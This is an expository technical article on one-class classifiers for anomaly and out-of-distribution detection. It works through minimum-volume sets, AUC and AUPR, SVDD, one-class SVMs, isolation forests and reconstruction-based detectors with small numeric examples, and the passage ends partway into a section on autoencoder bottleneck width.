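# One-class classifiers for anomaly and out-of-distribution detection: why tight decision boundaries are hard to learn and to evaluate

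## What a one-class classifier has to learn

A one-class classifier learns from examples of a single class and then decides whether each new input belongs to it. The examples are called normal data, where "normal" means ordinary, not normally distributed. An anomaly is any input from outside the normal class. Tax (2001) used fruit to explain the difference from ordinary classification in *One-class classification*, a doctoral thesis from Delft. A classifier trained to tell apples from pears will label every input as one or the other, even dirt. A one-class classifier trained on the same apples and pears should reject the dirt, even though it has never seen any.

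One-class classification suits problems where data from one class is plentiful and data from the other is scarce. Machine monitoring is the standard example. An engineer can measure a healthy pump all day, but Tax pointed out that collecting examples of every fault would mean destroying the machine in all possible ways. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, give jet engine vibrations, medical data and network intrusions as further examples. *Needle in a Haystack* (2026), a study of rare malignant cells, trained two one-class methods on 9,185 images of normal bone marrow cells, then tested them on finding 396 abnormal images in a pool of 8,269.

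A one-class classifier can also screen the inputs to another model. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. The food classifier should reject the selfie, but without a check on its inputs it will label the photo as one of the dishes it was trained to recognize.

The name "one-class classifier" comes from target recognition, the military problem of telling targets from everything else a sensor picks up. It appears in *Constrained neural network architectures for target recognition* (1992), a conference paper that Moya co-wrote. In *One-class classifier networks for target recognition applications* (1993), Moya identified the main obstacle as open decision boundaries, which cause many neural networks to fail at the task. A decision boundary separates the inputs a classifier accepts from those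 it rejects. A closed boundary surrounds the accepted inputs on all sides, while an open one lets the accepted region extend without limit in some direction. In *Network constraints and multiobjective optimization for one-class classification* (1996), Moya and Hush built a network that forms closed, ellipsoidal boundaries.

### Anomaly detection and out-of-distribution detection

Anomaly detection is the broader field, and its terminology is inconsistent. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) sort most anomaly detection methods into three groups: those that estimate how probable an input is, those that draw a boundary directly, and those that try to reconstruct the input and measure the error. They call only the boundary group one-class classification, whereas Tax used the term for all three because all three can learn from normal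 data alone.

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. This definition covers most anomalies, but researchers usually use "OOD detection" to mean that a classifier with several labelled classes must flag unfamiliar inputs while still classifying familiar ones. Open-set recognition is nearly the same task. A model learns K of the N classes in a dataset and must detect inputs from the rest. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei et al., 2021) treats one-class classification as the extreme case where K is 1.

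The surveys disagree about whether anomaly detection assumes that all the training data are normal. Salehi and colleagues use the term for the setting where a few abnormal examples may have slipped into the training set, and call the clean setting one-class classification. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes anomaly detection as typically learning from normal samples only. The difference matters because Ruff and colleagues consider training sets that are entirely and confidently normal rather rare in practice, and a detector that encloses every training point will enclose the abnormal ones too.

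Anomalies can also be sensory or semantic. A cut in the weave of a carpet is a sensory anomaly because it shows in the low-level texture. A picture of a dog among pictures of cats is a semantic anomaly because only its subject is abnormal. Benchmarks for semantic anomalies often follow the one-versus-rest protocol, in which one class of a labelled dataset, such as a single handwritten digit from MNIST, serves as normal for training and all the other classes serve as abnormal in testing.

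By 2024 the familiar versions of that test were no longer hard for models with enough outside knowledge. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) reported scores of around 99% on common one-class image benchmarks for detectors built on CLIP, a model that links images with text. By then researchers were doing little work on the semantic problem and much more on industrial defects. But CLIP has already learned a great deal about things outside the normal class, so these scores are weak evidence about what a detector can learn from normal data alone.

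### The smallest region that holds most of the normal data

Whatever the method, the finished detector consists of an anomaly score and a threshold. The score is a number assigned to each input, with higher numbers meaning more abnormal. The acceptance region is the set of inputs that score below the threshold and therefore pass as normal. *Decomposing one-class support vector machine into an ensemble* (2026) and Yang and colleagues instead use a normality score, which must reach the threshold for an input to pass. The two conventions are equivalent, but a reader who mistakes one for the other will read the results backwards.

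To say what the acceptance region should be, suppose the normal data follow a probability density $p(x)$, and pick a share $\alpha$ of normal inputs that one is willing to reject. Plenty of regions hold the remaining $1-\alpha$. The target is the smallest of them:

$$C_\alpha = \arg\min_C \{\mathrm{vol}(C) : P(C) \ge 1-\alpha\} = \{x : p(x) > \tau_\alpha\}$$

$P(C)$ is the probability that a normal input falls in the region $C$, and vol is the region's size (length in one dimension, area in two, and so on). The middle expression defines a minimum-volume set. The expression on the right is a density level set, the set of all points where the density exceeds a cut-off $\tau_\alpha$.

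The smallest region that holds a given share of the normal data is also a level set of their density. If a region leaves out a patch where normal data are dense and includes one where they are sparse, part of the sparse patch can be swapped for a part of the dense patch that holds the same probability. The dense part takes up less room, so the region shrinks but still holds the same share of the normal data. Such swaps remain possible until every point inside the region is at least as dense as every point outside, which makes the region a level set.

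According to Scott and Nowak's *Learning Minimum Volume Sets* (2006), the two descriptions can differ exactly when the density has a plateau at the cut-off height. If the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for instance, any 95% of the interval is as small as any other. A Gaussian in several dimensions has no plateau, so the two descriptions agree, and the region is a solid ellipsoid. (Scott and Nowak use $\alpha$ for the share of data enclosed, while Ruff and colleagues use it for the share left out.) Scott and Nowak also prefer to fix the share of data and let the cut-off follow, because density values depend on units. Switching a length from metres to millimetres divides every density by a thousand, but the region that holds 95% of the data stays the same.

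All this assumes that some region of limited size holds most of the normal data, which Ruff and colleagues call the concentration assumption. The assumption can hold even when the data has no hard limit. For example, a Gaussian extends to infinity in both directions, but 95% of its mass lies within about two standard deviations of the centre.

A detector can reach the target by estimating $p$ everywhere and thresholding it at $\tau_\alpha$. This means learning every level set when only one is needed, and for the classic flexible estimators, the number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Methods that learn a single boundary directly are therefore appealing. Ideally, that boundary is tight, meaning that it is closed and encloses little space that normal data do not occupy.

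### Counting false alarms, guessing at misses

A detector's false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs it rejects, and its miss rate is the share of abnormal inputs it accepts. Raising $\alpha$ shrinks the region, which reduces misses but increases false alarms. Ruff and colleagues suggest a high $\alpha$ where a miss has serious consequences, as in medical diagnosis, and a lower one for monitoring tasks where operators would otherwise get too many alarms.

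Running the detector on normal data held out from training and counting the rejections gives an estimate of its false alarm rate. If it rejects 50 of 1,000 inputs, the rate is about 5%, give or take about 1.5 percentage points, and more data will narrow the margin. Estimating the miss rate would require abnormal inputs in the proportions in which they will occur in use, and one-class classification assumes that nobody has them. Tax called this the main complication of one-class classification. A detector that accepts every input has a false alarm rate of zero, so testing it on normal data alone can't reveal that it misses every anomaly.

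Very different regions can accept the same share of the normal data, as a one-dimensional example shows. If the normal data follow a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 contains 95% of them, and so does the half-line below 1.645. Both regions give a 5% false alarm rate, so no amount of held-out normal data will distinguish them by that measure. Yet the half-line accepts an input at −10, where the density is below $10^{-22}$ and a normal input will practically never occur. An even worse detector, which rejects only the inputs between −0.063 and 0.063, also has a 5% false alarm rate, although it rejects the most typical inputs and accepts all others, however far they are from 0.

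Only the requirement of small volume distinguishes these regions. The interval is 3.92 long, and the other two are infinitely long. Tax and Duin (2001) describe the same problem in terms of the boundary. A two-class problem has examples on both sides of the boundary, but a one-class problem has them on only one side, so it is hard to decide how closely the boundary should fit the data in each direction.

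Volume serves as a proxy for the miss rate under an assumption that Tax stated openly, that anomalies are spread evenly over a bounded area around the normal data. The miss rate is then proportional to the volume of the acceptance region, so the smallest region misses the fewest anomalies. With other distributions of anomalies, the smallest region may not be the best. Suppose the anomalies are also Gaussian, with the same spread as the normal data but centred on 3. The half-line misses about 9% of them and the interval about 15%. If the anomalies are centred on −3 instead, the half-line misses practically all of them, while the interval still misses 15%. An engineer who knows that a fault can only push a reading upwards should therefore use the half-line, but someone who knows nothing about the faults has better reason to close the region on both sides.

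Steinwart and colleagues stress that which points count as anomalies depends on both the cut-off and the measure of volume, which many popular algorithms implicitly take to be uniform. Suppose the logarithm of a positive quantity is standard Gaussian. The smallest region containing 95% of the data corresponds to readings between 0.14 and 7.1 if volume is measured on the log scale, and between 0.03 and 5.2 if it is measured on the raw scale. A reading of 6 is therefore normal on the log scale and abnormal on the raw scale, even though the data and the false alarm rate are the same.

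Steinwart and colleagues knew of no method that uses normal test data to estimate, with guaranteed accuracy, how far a learned region departs from the true level set, and they wrote that they "strongly believe that such a method cannot exist". They instead proposed measuring a weighted sum of the false alarm rate and the size of the acceptance region on the chosen yardstick. They proved that detectors approach the true level set exactly when this sum approaches its minimum. Researchers can therefore rank detectors without any real anomalies, provided they accept the yardstick.

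The size of the accepted region is also hard to measure in many dimensions. The obvious method is to scatter random points over a box around the data and count how many the detector accepts. Tax considered a ball that just fits inside its box, which in two dimensions fills 79% of the box. By the same formula, it fills a quarter of one percent in ten dimensions and about one part in 40 million in twenty. Almost every random point then lands outside, whether the boundary is tight or several times too large. Random points like these can also be labelled "abnormal" and used for training, in which case they are called synthetic anomalies.

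### AUC and AUPR

Researchers need anomalies to compare how often detectors miss them, so they build a test set of labelled normal and abnormal inputs and check how well the anomaly score ranks the abnormal inputs above the normal ones. They usually summarize the result with the AUC, or AUROC, which is the probability that a random abnormal input scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and chance gives 0.5.

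If three normal inputs have scores 1, 2 and 4, and two abnormal inputs have scores 3 and 5, there are six pairs of one normal and one abnormal input. The abnormal input scores higher in every pair except the one with scores 3 and 4, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUC stands for "area under the curve", here the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of anomalies caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies over all its values. The AUC doesn't depend on any single threshold, which makes it convenient but also means it doesn't measure where any actual boundary lies. Tax thought that a detector that rejects more than half of the normal data is too strict to describe them, and counted only the part of the curve between 5% and 50% false alarms.

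AUPR is the area under the curve of precision against recall. With abnormal as the positive class, precision is the share of flagged inputs that are abnormal, and recall is the share of abnormal inputs that the detector flags. A common estimate of the area averages the precision at each anomaly found. In the example, as the threshold drops, the detector first flags the abnormal input with score 5, at a precision of 1, then the normal input with score 4, then the abnormal input with score 3, at a precision of 2/3. The average of the two precisions is 0.83, which happens to equal the AUC here.

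If each normal input appears ten times instead of once, the AUC stays at 0.83 because the proportion of correctly ordered pairs is unchanged. But ten normal inputs with a score of 4 now rank above the anomaly with a score of 3, so the precision at that anomaly falls to 2 in 12 and the AUPR drops to 0.58.

The chance level also changes, because it equals the positive class's share of the test set. For the bone marrow images in *Needle in a Haystack*, it is 396 out of 8,269, or 0.048. Yang and colleagues note a second variant of AUPR that treats normal as the positive class. Its chance level on the same images is 0.952, so an AUPR of 0.9 would be worse than guessing, although the same score would be excellent with anomalies as the positive class.

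## One-class SVMs and isolation forests: how they enclose the data

Support vector data description (SVDD), the one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) and the isolation forest appeared between 1999 and 2008, and researchers still use them as baselines. All three are simple enough to work through by hand on a few numbers and see exactly where the boundary falls. SVDD and the one-class SVM find the boundary by solving a geometric problem. The isolation forest splits the data at random, and its acceptance region can extend without limit even when the data are five numbers on a line.

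### The smallest sphere

Tax and Duin (1999), in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*, proposed drawing the smallest sphere that contains most of the training data. If the sphere had to contain every point, a single bad reading could inflate it enormously, so SVDD lets points lie outside at a price:

$$\min_{c,\,R,\,\xi}\;\Big(R^2+\sum_{i}\frac{\xi_i}{\nu n}\Big)\quad\text{where}\quad \xi_i\ge 0\quad\text{and}\quad \|x_i-c\|^2-R^2\le\xi_i$$

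Here $c$ is the centre, $R$ the radius and $n$ the number of training points. The slack variable $\xi_i$ is zero for a point inside the sphere and, for a point outside, the amount by which its squared distance from the centre exceeds $R^2$. The parameter $\nu$ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller $\nu$ penalises slack more heavily. The anomaly score of a new input is its squared distance from the centre, and the threshold is $R^2$.

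In one dimension a sphere is an interval, and the smallest interval that contains the five readings 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 has $R^2 = 25$. With $\nu = 0.5$, each unit of slack adds $1/(0.5 \times 5) = 0.4$ to the objective, and the best interval runs from 1 to 7.4, with its centre at 4.2. It leaves out 0 and 10, whose slacks are 7.4 and 23.4. Its objective is $10.24 + 0.4 \times 30.8 = 22.56$, compared with 25 for the interval that contains all five readings.

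This boundary is closed but not tight. The interval accepts everything between 3 and 7.4, where there are no readings, and rejects 0, which is next to 1. This happens because the centre is a weighted average of the training points, in which no point can weigh more than $1/(\nu n)$. Here 0 and 10 each have the maximum weight of 0.4, and 1 has the remaining 0.2. So the reading at 10 still shifts the centre, even though it lies outside the sphere. If it moves to 100, the interval runs from 1 to 79.4.

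A single sphere also fits badly when the normal data form two clusters or a ring. SVDD gets around this with a kernel, a function $k(x,y)$ that measures how similar two inputs are. Mathematically, the kernel is the dot product of $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(y)$, the images of the two inputs in another space, called the feature space. SVDD needs only these dot products, so it can fit a sphere in the feature space without ever computing the images, and that sphere can correspond to a very irregular region of the original space. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

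$$k(x,y)=\exp(-\gamma\|x-y\|^2)$$

The kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A larger $\gamma$ makes it fall faster, so the kernel is narrower.

### A plane between the data and the origin

The one-class SVM, which Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, introduced, uses a plane instead of a sphere. It looks for the plane in feature space that has most of the data on one side and the origin on the other, and that lies as far from the origin as possible. Vapnik and Lerner had tried the same thing in 1963, but their method could only draw planes in the original space and had no way of leaving out outliers. Schölkopf and colleagues suspect that these two limits are why the idea lay unused for more than three decades. Their version solves

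$$\min_{w,\,\rho,\,\xi}\; \tfrac12\|w\|^2-\rho+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle w,\phi(x_i)\rangle\ge\rho-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0$$

The vector $w$ is perpendicular to the plane, and the plane's distance from the origin is $\rho/\|w\|$. As in SVDD, slack lets some points fall on the wrong side. The solution for $w$ is a weighted sum of the training images, with weights $\alpha_i$ that lie between 0 and $1/(\nu n)$ and add up to 1. The anomaly score is therefore

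$$s(x)=\rho-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x)$$

and an input passes unless its score is above zero. (Schölkopf and colleagues use the opposite sign, so that positive values are normal.) Training points with a weight above zero are called support vectors. All the others could be deleted after training without changing the boundary.

The parameter $\nu$ is an upper limit on the share of training points outside the boundary and a lower limit on the share that are support vectors, a result known as the $\nu$-property. Both limits follow from the cap of $1/(\nu n)$ on each weight. Every point outside the boundary has this maximum weight, and the weights add up to 1, so at most $\nu n$ points can be outside. For the same reason, it takes at least $\nu n$ support vectors to reach a total of 1. On a toy problem with $\nu = 0.5$, Schölkopf and colleagues found 43% of the points outside and 54% support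 vectors. With $\nu = 0.1$, the figures were 3% and 24%. They also proved that, for a kernel like the Gaussian and data from a continuous distribution, both shares converge to $\nu$ as the training set grows.

### Why the linear kernel leaves the region open

With a linear kernel, $k(x,y)$ is the ordinary dot product and the feature space is the original space, so the acceptance region is everything on one side of a plane. Suppose the normal readings run from 3 to 5 and $\nu$ is small enough that none of them fall outside. The solution is $w = 3$ and $\rho = 9$, so the anomaly score is $9 - 3x$ and every reading from 3 upwards passes. A reading of 5,000 gets a lower anomaly score than any of the training data, so it is treated as more normal than all of them.

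The origin is also an arbitrary reference point here. Data often lie on all sides of it, for instance after the mean is subtracted, a common preprocessing step, and then no plane can separate the data from the origin. Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing one-class support vector machine into an ensemble of one-data support vector*, call a one-class SVM with a linear kernel "generally nonsense". In their tests with the larger class as normal, the linear kernel's average AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. SVDD with a linear kernel still gives a closed sphere, though it may be loose, so SVDD and the one-class SVM are not interchangeable in general.

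The Gaussian kernel solves both problems. Every input has a similarity of 1 to itself, so every image lies at distance 1 from the origin. All similarities are positive, so any two images are less than a right angle apart. Schölkopf and colleagues showed that a plane can therefore separate any dataset from the origin. The origin also becomes a reasonable stand-in for abnormal inputs, because its dot product with $w$ is zero, and an input far from all the training points has a weighted sum of similarities close to zero. Since $\rho$ is positive, the one-class SVM rejects such inputs in every direction, so the region it accepts is bounded.

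The region can extend only a limited distance from the training points. The weights add up to 1, so the weighted sum can't exceed the largest single similarity. An accepted input must therefore have a similarity of at least $\rho$ to some training point, so it lies within $\sqrt{\ln(1/\rho)/\gamma}$ of that point. For $\gamma = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, this distance is about 0.83.

### Why SVDD and the one-class SVM coincide under a Gaussian kernel

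The squared distance of an image from the centre of the SVDD sphere is

$$\|\phi(x)-c\|^2=k(x,x)-2\sum_{i}\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x)+\|c\|^2$$

With a Gaussian kernel, $k(x,x)$ is always 1, and $\|c\|^2$ is the same for every input. Only the middle term varies, and it contains the same weighted sum of similarities that the one-class SVM uses. The larger this sum is, the closer the input is to the centre.

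The weights are the same too. SVDD chooses them to maximize $\sum_i\alpha_i k(x_i,x_i)-\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j k(x_i,x_j)$, while the one-class SVM minimizes the double sum alone. When every $k(x_i,x_i)$ is 1, the single sum is always 1, so both methods solve the same problem under the same limits on the weights. Geometrically, all the images lie on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, and the SVDD sphere and the plane cut off the same cap of it.

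*Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) notes that with this kernel both methods converge to a density level set as the data grow, which is the ideal region described in the previous section. This supports the principle behind both methods, but because the guarantee concerns unlimited data, it does not help an engineer with 500 readings choose $\gamma$. The paper's own method, Deep SVDD, replaces the fixed kernel with a trained neural network.

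### Far from the data, all scores look alike

The Gaussian kernel encloses the data in a bounded region because similarity approaches zero with distance, but this also makes the score nearly constant far outside the region. Suppose the training points are 0 and 4 and $\gamma = 1$. By symmetry, each has a weight of one half, and $\rho$ is 0.50. The weighted sum is about $3 \times 10^{-22}$ for an input at 11 and even smaller for one at 11,000. Both anomaly scores therefore equal $\rho$ in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

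This doesn't affect whether the detector rejects them. But an operator who sorts alarms by score can't tell a slightly odd reading from an absurd one once both are well outside the data.

With many features, normal inputs can also fall in the flat part. If 100 independent features each have a variance of 1, the squared distance between two normal inputs is about 200. At $\gamma = 1$ their similarity is $e^{-200}$, so new normal inputs, like abnormal ones, have almost no similarity to the training data. A common default sets $\gamma$ to 1 divided by the product of the number of features and the variance of the data. In this example that gives $\gamma = 0.01$ and a typical similarity between normal inputs of $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14.

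### How kernel width sets tightness

The same two training points, 0 and 4, show what happens in a gap between normal data. Set $\nu = 1$, which forces every weight to its cap of $1/n$, here one half. The weighted sum is then the average similarity to the training points, and Schölkopf and colleagues observe that the method becomes a Parzen window estimate, also called a kernel density estimate, with a threshold. Let the threshold be the value at the training points themselves. (Smaller values of $\nu$ would give these two points the same weights and put the threshold in the same place.)

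With $\gamma = 1$, the average similarity is 0.50 at each training point and 0.018 at the midpoint, 2, so the detector rejects the midpoint. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the average similarity is 0.60 at each training point and 0.67 at the midpoint, so the detector accepts the whole gap from 0 to 4 and scores the midpoint as more normal than either training point. The detector starts accepting the midpoint when $\gamma$ falls below about 0.15.

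At very small values of $\gamma$, the kernel is approximately $1-\gamma\|x-y\|^2$. The score then depends only on the weighted average of the squared distances to the training points, so the acceptance region is again a sphere, with the slack space that a sphere leaves around the data. At very large values of $\gamma$, each training point is similar only to itself, and the acceptance region shrinks to small, isolated regions around training points. Both extremes give closed regions, and both can satisfy the $\nu$-property on the training data.

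A narrow kernel can also prevent slack from leaving outliers outside the boundary. With $\nu = 0.5$ as before but a Gaussian kernel with $\gamma = 1$, the solution rejects none of the five readings 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. All five are support vectors that lie exactly on the boundary, and the reading at 10 has its own separate region. It would fall outside only if $\nu$ exceeded 0.72. Schölkopf and colleagues saw the same effect on their toy data, where the method started to treat the outliers as "meaningful points" when $\gamma$ was five times larger. If the training set contains a few unnoticed faults, a narrow kernel can therefore fit a tight boundary around each of them.

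### Choosing the settings without abnormal data

$\nu$ is the easier of the two settings to choose. If the training data are clean, the user can set it to the false alarm rate they will tolerate. If the data contain bad examples, the user can set it to a guess at their share, although this may not be enough to exclude them, as the five readings show.

The kernel width is harder to set, because held-out normal data can expose a kernel that is too narrow but not one that is too wide. Suppose new normal readings scatter by about half a unit around 0 and 4. At $\gamma = 1$, a reading of 0.5 has an average similarity of 0.39, below the threshold of 0.50, so it sets off a false alarm. At $\gamma = 0.1$, its average similarity is 0.63, above the threshold of 0.60, so it passes. The errors from a kernel that is too wide occur in the gap between the two clusters, where no normal reading lands.

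This suggests starting with a wide kernel and narrowing it until the false alarm rate on held-out data rises clearly above $\nu$. The result is roughly the tightest boundary that the normal data can justify. This takes a fair amount of held-out data, because a small sample gives only an imprecise estimate of the false alarm rate. With only a few features, one could also compare kernel widths by the volume each accepts, similar to the approach of Steinwart and colleagues.

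Another option is to keep the narrow kernel and lower the similarity threshold. Schölkopf and colleagues concluded from their error bounds that a detector should use a lower threshold on new data than the $\rho$ found in training. With $\gamma = 1$ and a threshold of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the two-point detector accepts everything within 0.71 of either training point, including the reading of 0.5, and still rejects the middle of the gap. The kernel width determines whether the region can follow the shape of the data, and the threshold determines how much margin it leaves around the data.

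Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledged that they had not solved the problem of choosing a kernel width. In their experiment on handwritten digits, they used a width that was common for ordinary classifiers on the same images. They added the class labels to the inputs as ten extra features so that a wrongly labelled digit would stand out as an outlier, and most of the 20 worst outliers were atypical or mislabelled. But the people who had chosen that width had examples of every class, which are not available in a one-class problem. A quarter of a century later, Hayashi and colleagues still list sensitivity to these settings as a limitation. They suggest combining models with many different settings, which is slower.

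### What the optimization adds

Equal weights turn the one-class SVM into a density estimate, which raises the question of how much optimizing the weights helps. To speed up the method, Hayashi and colleagues trained a separate one-class SVM on each training point. A single point must have a weight of 1, so there is nothing to optimize, and the score depends only on the similarity to that point. Summing these scores over all the points gives a kernel density estimate. Averaged over 27 datasets, its AUC was only about one percentage point below that of the optimized version.

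A sum over every training point is slow to evaluate, so one variant keeps only the most abnormal points, on the grounds that these are the support vectors. On 86,672 training points, ordinary training took almost eight minutes, and the variant that kept 1,000 points took half a second.

But the outermost points alone do not always make a good detector. With a narrow kernel, they may form a shell around a hole that contains most of the normal data, just as 0 and 4 leave 2 uncovered when $\gamma = 1$. This may be what happened on one dataset of handwritten digits, where the AUC was 0.40 with the 200 most abnormal points and 0.97 with all of them. The optimized version is penalized for such a hole, because every training point that scores below $\rho$ adds slack to the objective. It therefore has to give some weight to interior points whenever the outer ones fail to cover them. This way, it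 keeps few points while still covering the rest.

### Isolation forests count random cuts

Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced the isolation forest in 2008. It relies on the observation that a few random cuts usually separate an unusual point from the rest, whereas a point in the middle of a cluster takes many.

Szalai and Horváth (2026), in *RIFT*, set out the procedure. To build a tree, the algorithm draws a random subsample of the training data, by default 256 points. It picks one feature at random, then a split value at random between the smallest and largest values of that feature in the subsample, and divides the points into those below and those above. It repeats this within each part until every point is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth. The path length $h(x)$ is the number of splits that an input passes on its way down. The forest averages it over many trees, by default 100, and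 converts it to a score:

$$s(x)=2^{-\mathbb{E}[h(x)]/c(\psi)},\qquad c(\psi)=2H_{\psi-1}-\frac{2(\psi-1)}{\psi}$$

Here $\psi$ is the subsample size and $H_m$ is the sum $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1m$. The constant $c(\psi)$ is a typical path length for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 points. An input with this average path length scores 0.5, and one isolated after three splits on average scores 0.82.

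For one-dimensional data there is an exact formula for the average path length of a training point, which Zheng and colleagues derived in 2025 and for which Szalai and Horváth give a short proof. It assumes infinitely many trees, each grown on all the data with no depth limit. Every gap between neighbouring points contributes its length divided by the distance from the point in question to the far end of the gap. For the reading at 10 among 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, this gives

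$$\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{9}+\frac{1}{8}+\frac{7}{7}\approx 1.34$$

The first split has a 70% chance of landing between 3 and 10, which isolates the 10 at once. The reading at 2 has an average path length of 3.38. The scores are 0.70 for 10, 0.40 for 2, and 0.50 for 0, which is at the other edge.

The isolation forest has no kernel width to choose, and changing a feature's units doesn't affect it, because the split values scale with the data. But it also has no setting like $\gamma$ that makes the region follow the data more closely.

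### Beyond the edge of the data

The algorithm places splits only between the smallest and largest values in the current group of points. An input above the largest training value therefore falls on the same side of every split as the largest point in the subsample and ends up in the same leaf. In the example, 11 and 11 million both score 0.70, the same as 10.

So in one dimension, a forest that accepts its largest training value also accepts every larger value, and one that accepts its smallest also accepts every smaller value. With a threshold of 0.6 in the example, the forest rejects 10 and everything above it, but it accepts 0, which scores slightly above 0.5, and therefore every value below 0, including −1,000,000. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 excludes these values, but the forest then also rejects 0, an ordinary training reading.

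The scores at the edge are also rather low. If 256 training values are evenly spaced, the formula gives the outermost ones a path length of 6.1 and a score of 0.66. No new input can score higher, however extreme. An outlier in the training sample could score above 0.9, because the trees could have split it off from the other values. Isolation forests were designed to find anomalies in the same data they are built from, and they lose that advantage in one-class classification, where the outliers are not in the training data.

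With several features, the flat scores turn into bands parallel to the axes. Suppose the normal data form two clusters, one around (0, 10) and the other around (10, 0), and a new input arrives at (0, 0). An early split on the first feature will probably separate the clusters and group the new input with the one at (0, 10). All later splits on the second feature then fall within that cluster's range, near 10, and none fall in the gap between the cluster and the new input. The input therefore follows the same path down the tree as a point on the cluster's lower edge. The same thing happens with the other cluster if the first split is on the second feature. As a result, the forest gives (0, 0) a fairly normal score, although no training data are near it.

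Hariri and colleagues published the Extended Isolation Forest in 2019 to remove these bands. It cuts at random angles instead of parallel to the axes, so no direction is special. But each cut still passes through the range of the points being split. If an input moves outwards along a straight line, it eventually stays on the same side of every cut, and its score stops changing. The extension therefore makes the score map smoother but doesn't guarantee a closed region.

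Szalai and Horváth's method, RIFT, replaces random cuts with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight lines that links all the training points. For each point, it divides the length of every line in the tree by the distance from the point to the line's far end, then adds up the results. A high sum means the point is normal. On one-dimensional data, the tree is a chain and the sum equals the path length from the exact formula, so RIFT extends the logic of the isolation forest to more dimensions without the bands. The version that can score new inputs connects each one to the nearest training point with an extra line, which always adds exactly 1 to the sum.

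For a new input far from the data, all the other contributions shrink towards zero, so the sum approaches 1, its lowest possible value. Any cut-off above 1 therefore gives a closed region. With the five earlier readings, the sum is 3.53 for a new input at 0, 2.72 at −1 and 1.09 at −100, whereas an isolation forest would give all three the same score.

Even so, the region may not be tight. A new input at 6, in the empty stretch between 3 and 10, has a sum of 3.37, almost as high as at 0. This is because the long line across that stretch adds a lot to the sum at nearby inputs. In a sample of several hundred points, a single long line would matter much less.

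## Reconstruction scores and the inputs they accept by mistake

The third standard baseline compresses each input to a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. It is trained only on normal data, so it should rebuild normal inputs well and abnormal ones badly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the input and its rebuilt version. The weakness is that training does not penalize the model for rebuilding abnormal inputs just as well.

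### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest model of this kind. It finds the direction in which the training data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary second most, and so on, and keeps the first $d$ of them. If the columns of $V$ are the kept directions, each of length 1, and $\bar x$ is the mean of the training data, then the rebuilt input and the score are

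$$\hat x=\bar x+VV^\top(x-\bar x),\qquad s(x)=\|x-\hat x\|^2$$

The rebuilt input is the nearest point on a flat surface through the data (a line if $d$ is 1, a plane if $d$ is 2). The score is the squared distance from the input to that surface.

Suppose the normal data are Gaussian and centred on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 2 horizontally and 0.1 vertically. With $d=1$, PCA keeps only the horizontal direction, so it rebuilds $(x,y)$ as $(x,0)$ and the score is $y^2$. A threshold of 0.038 gives a false alarm rate of 5%. The detector rejects (0, 0.3), which scores 0.09. But it accepts (100, 0), which is 50 standard deviations from the centre, because PCA rebuilds that point exactly and its score is 0, the lowest possible. The acceptance region is a horizontal strip about 0.4 high and infinitely long.

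*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) extends an analysis from 1988 to prove that the same thing happens in any number of dimensions. PCA perfectly reconstructs some points at any distance from the training data, however large. Keeping fewer directions doesn't prevent this, as long as at least one remains.

In this example, a second check on the compressed number would bound the accepted region. PCA compresses (100, 0) to 100, while nearly all normal points compress to numbers between −4 and 4. The detector still needs to check the distance from the surface, because (0, 3) compresses to 0, the most typical value.

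### Autoencoders

An autoencoder does the same job with a neural network. One part, the encoder $E$, turns the input into a short code, and another, the decoder $D$, turns the code back into something the size of the input. The narrow layer that holds the code is the bottleneck, and the space of possible codes is the latent space. Training usually minimizes the mean squared error over the $n$ normal examples, each with $m$ features:

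$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1m\|x_i-D(E(x_i))\|^2$$

After training, the error on a single input serves as its anomaly score.

If the encoder and decoder are both linear, the best autoencoder finds the same flat surface as PCA, so it accepts the same distant points. A nonlinear network can bend the surface to follow curved data, but the surface can still extend beyond the data.

Bouman and Heskes use normal data on a diagonal line to show that an autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct points far from its training data. Suppose the data run from (1, 1) to (3, 3). The encoder averages the two coordinates and replaces a negative result with zero (ReLU), and the decoder copies the code into both coordinates. This network perfectly reconstructs all the normal data, but also (1000, 1000). It turns (−1000, −1000) into (0, 0), which is a huge error. The accepted region is therefore closed on one side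 and open on the other, and the training data had no influence on which side was open.

Bouman and Heskes also trained small ReLU networks on samples from one or two Gaussian clusters and from a noisy parabola, and found areas of very low error well outside the data. In networks with sigmoid units, whose output levels off at both ends, the low-error area stayed close to the data when there was a single cluster. When there were two clusters, a band between them had lower error than many normal points.

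### Choosing the width of the bottleneck

The bottleneck is supposed to prevent the network from copying every input. If the code is as long as the input, the network can learn to copy anything, and all scores approach zero. If the code is too short, the network can't represent the differences between normal inputs, so their scores rise to match those of anomalies.

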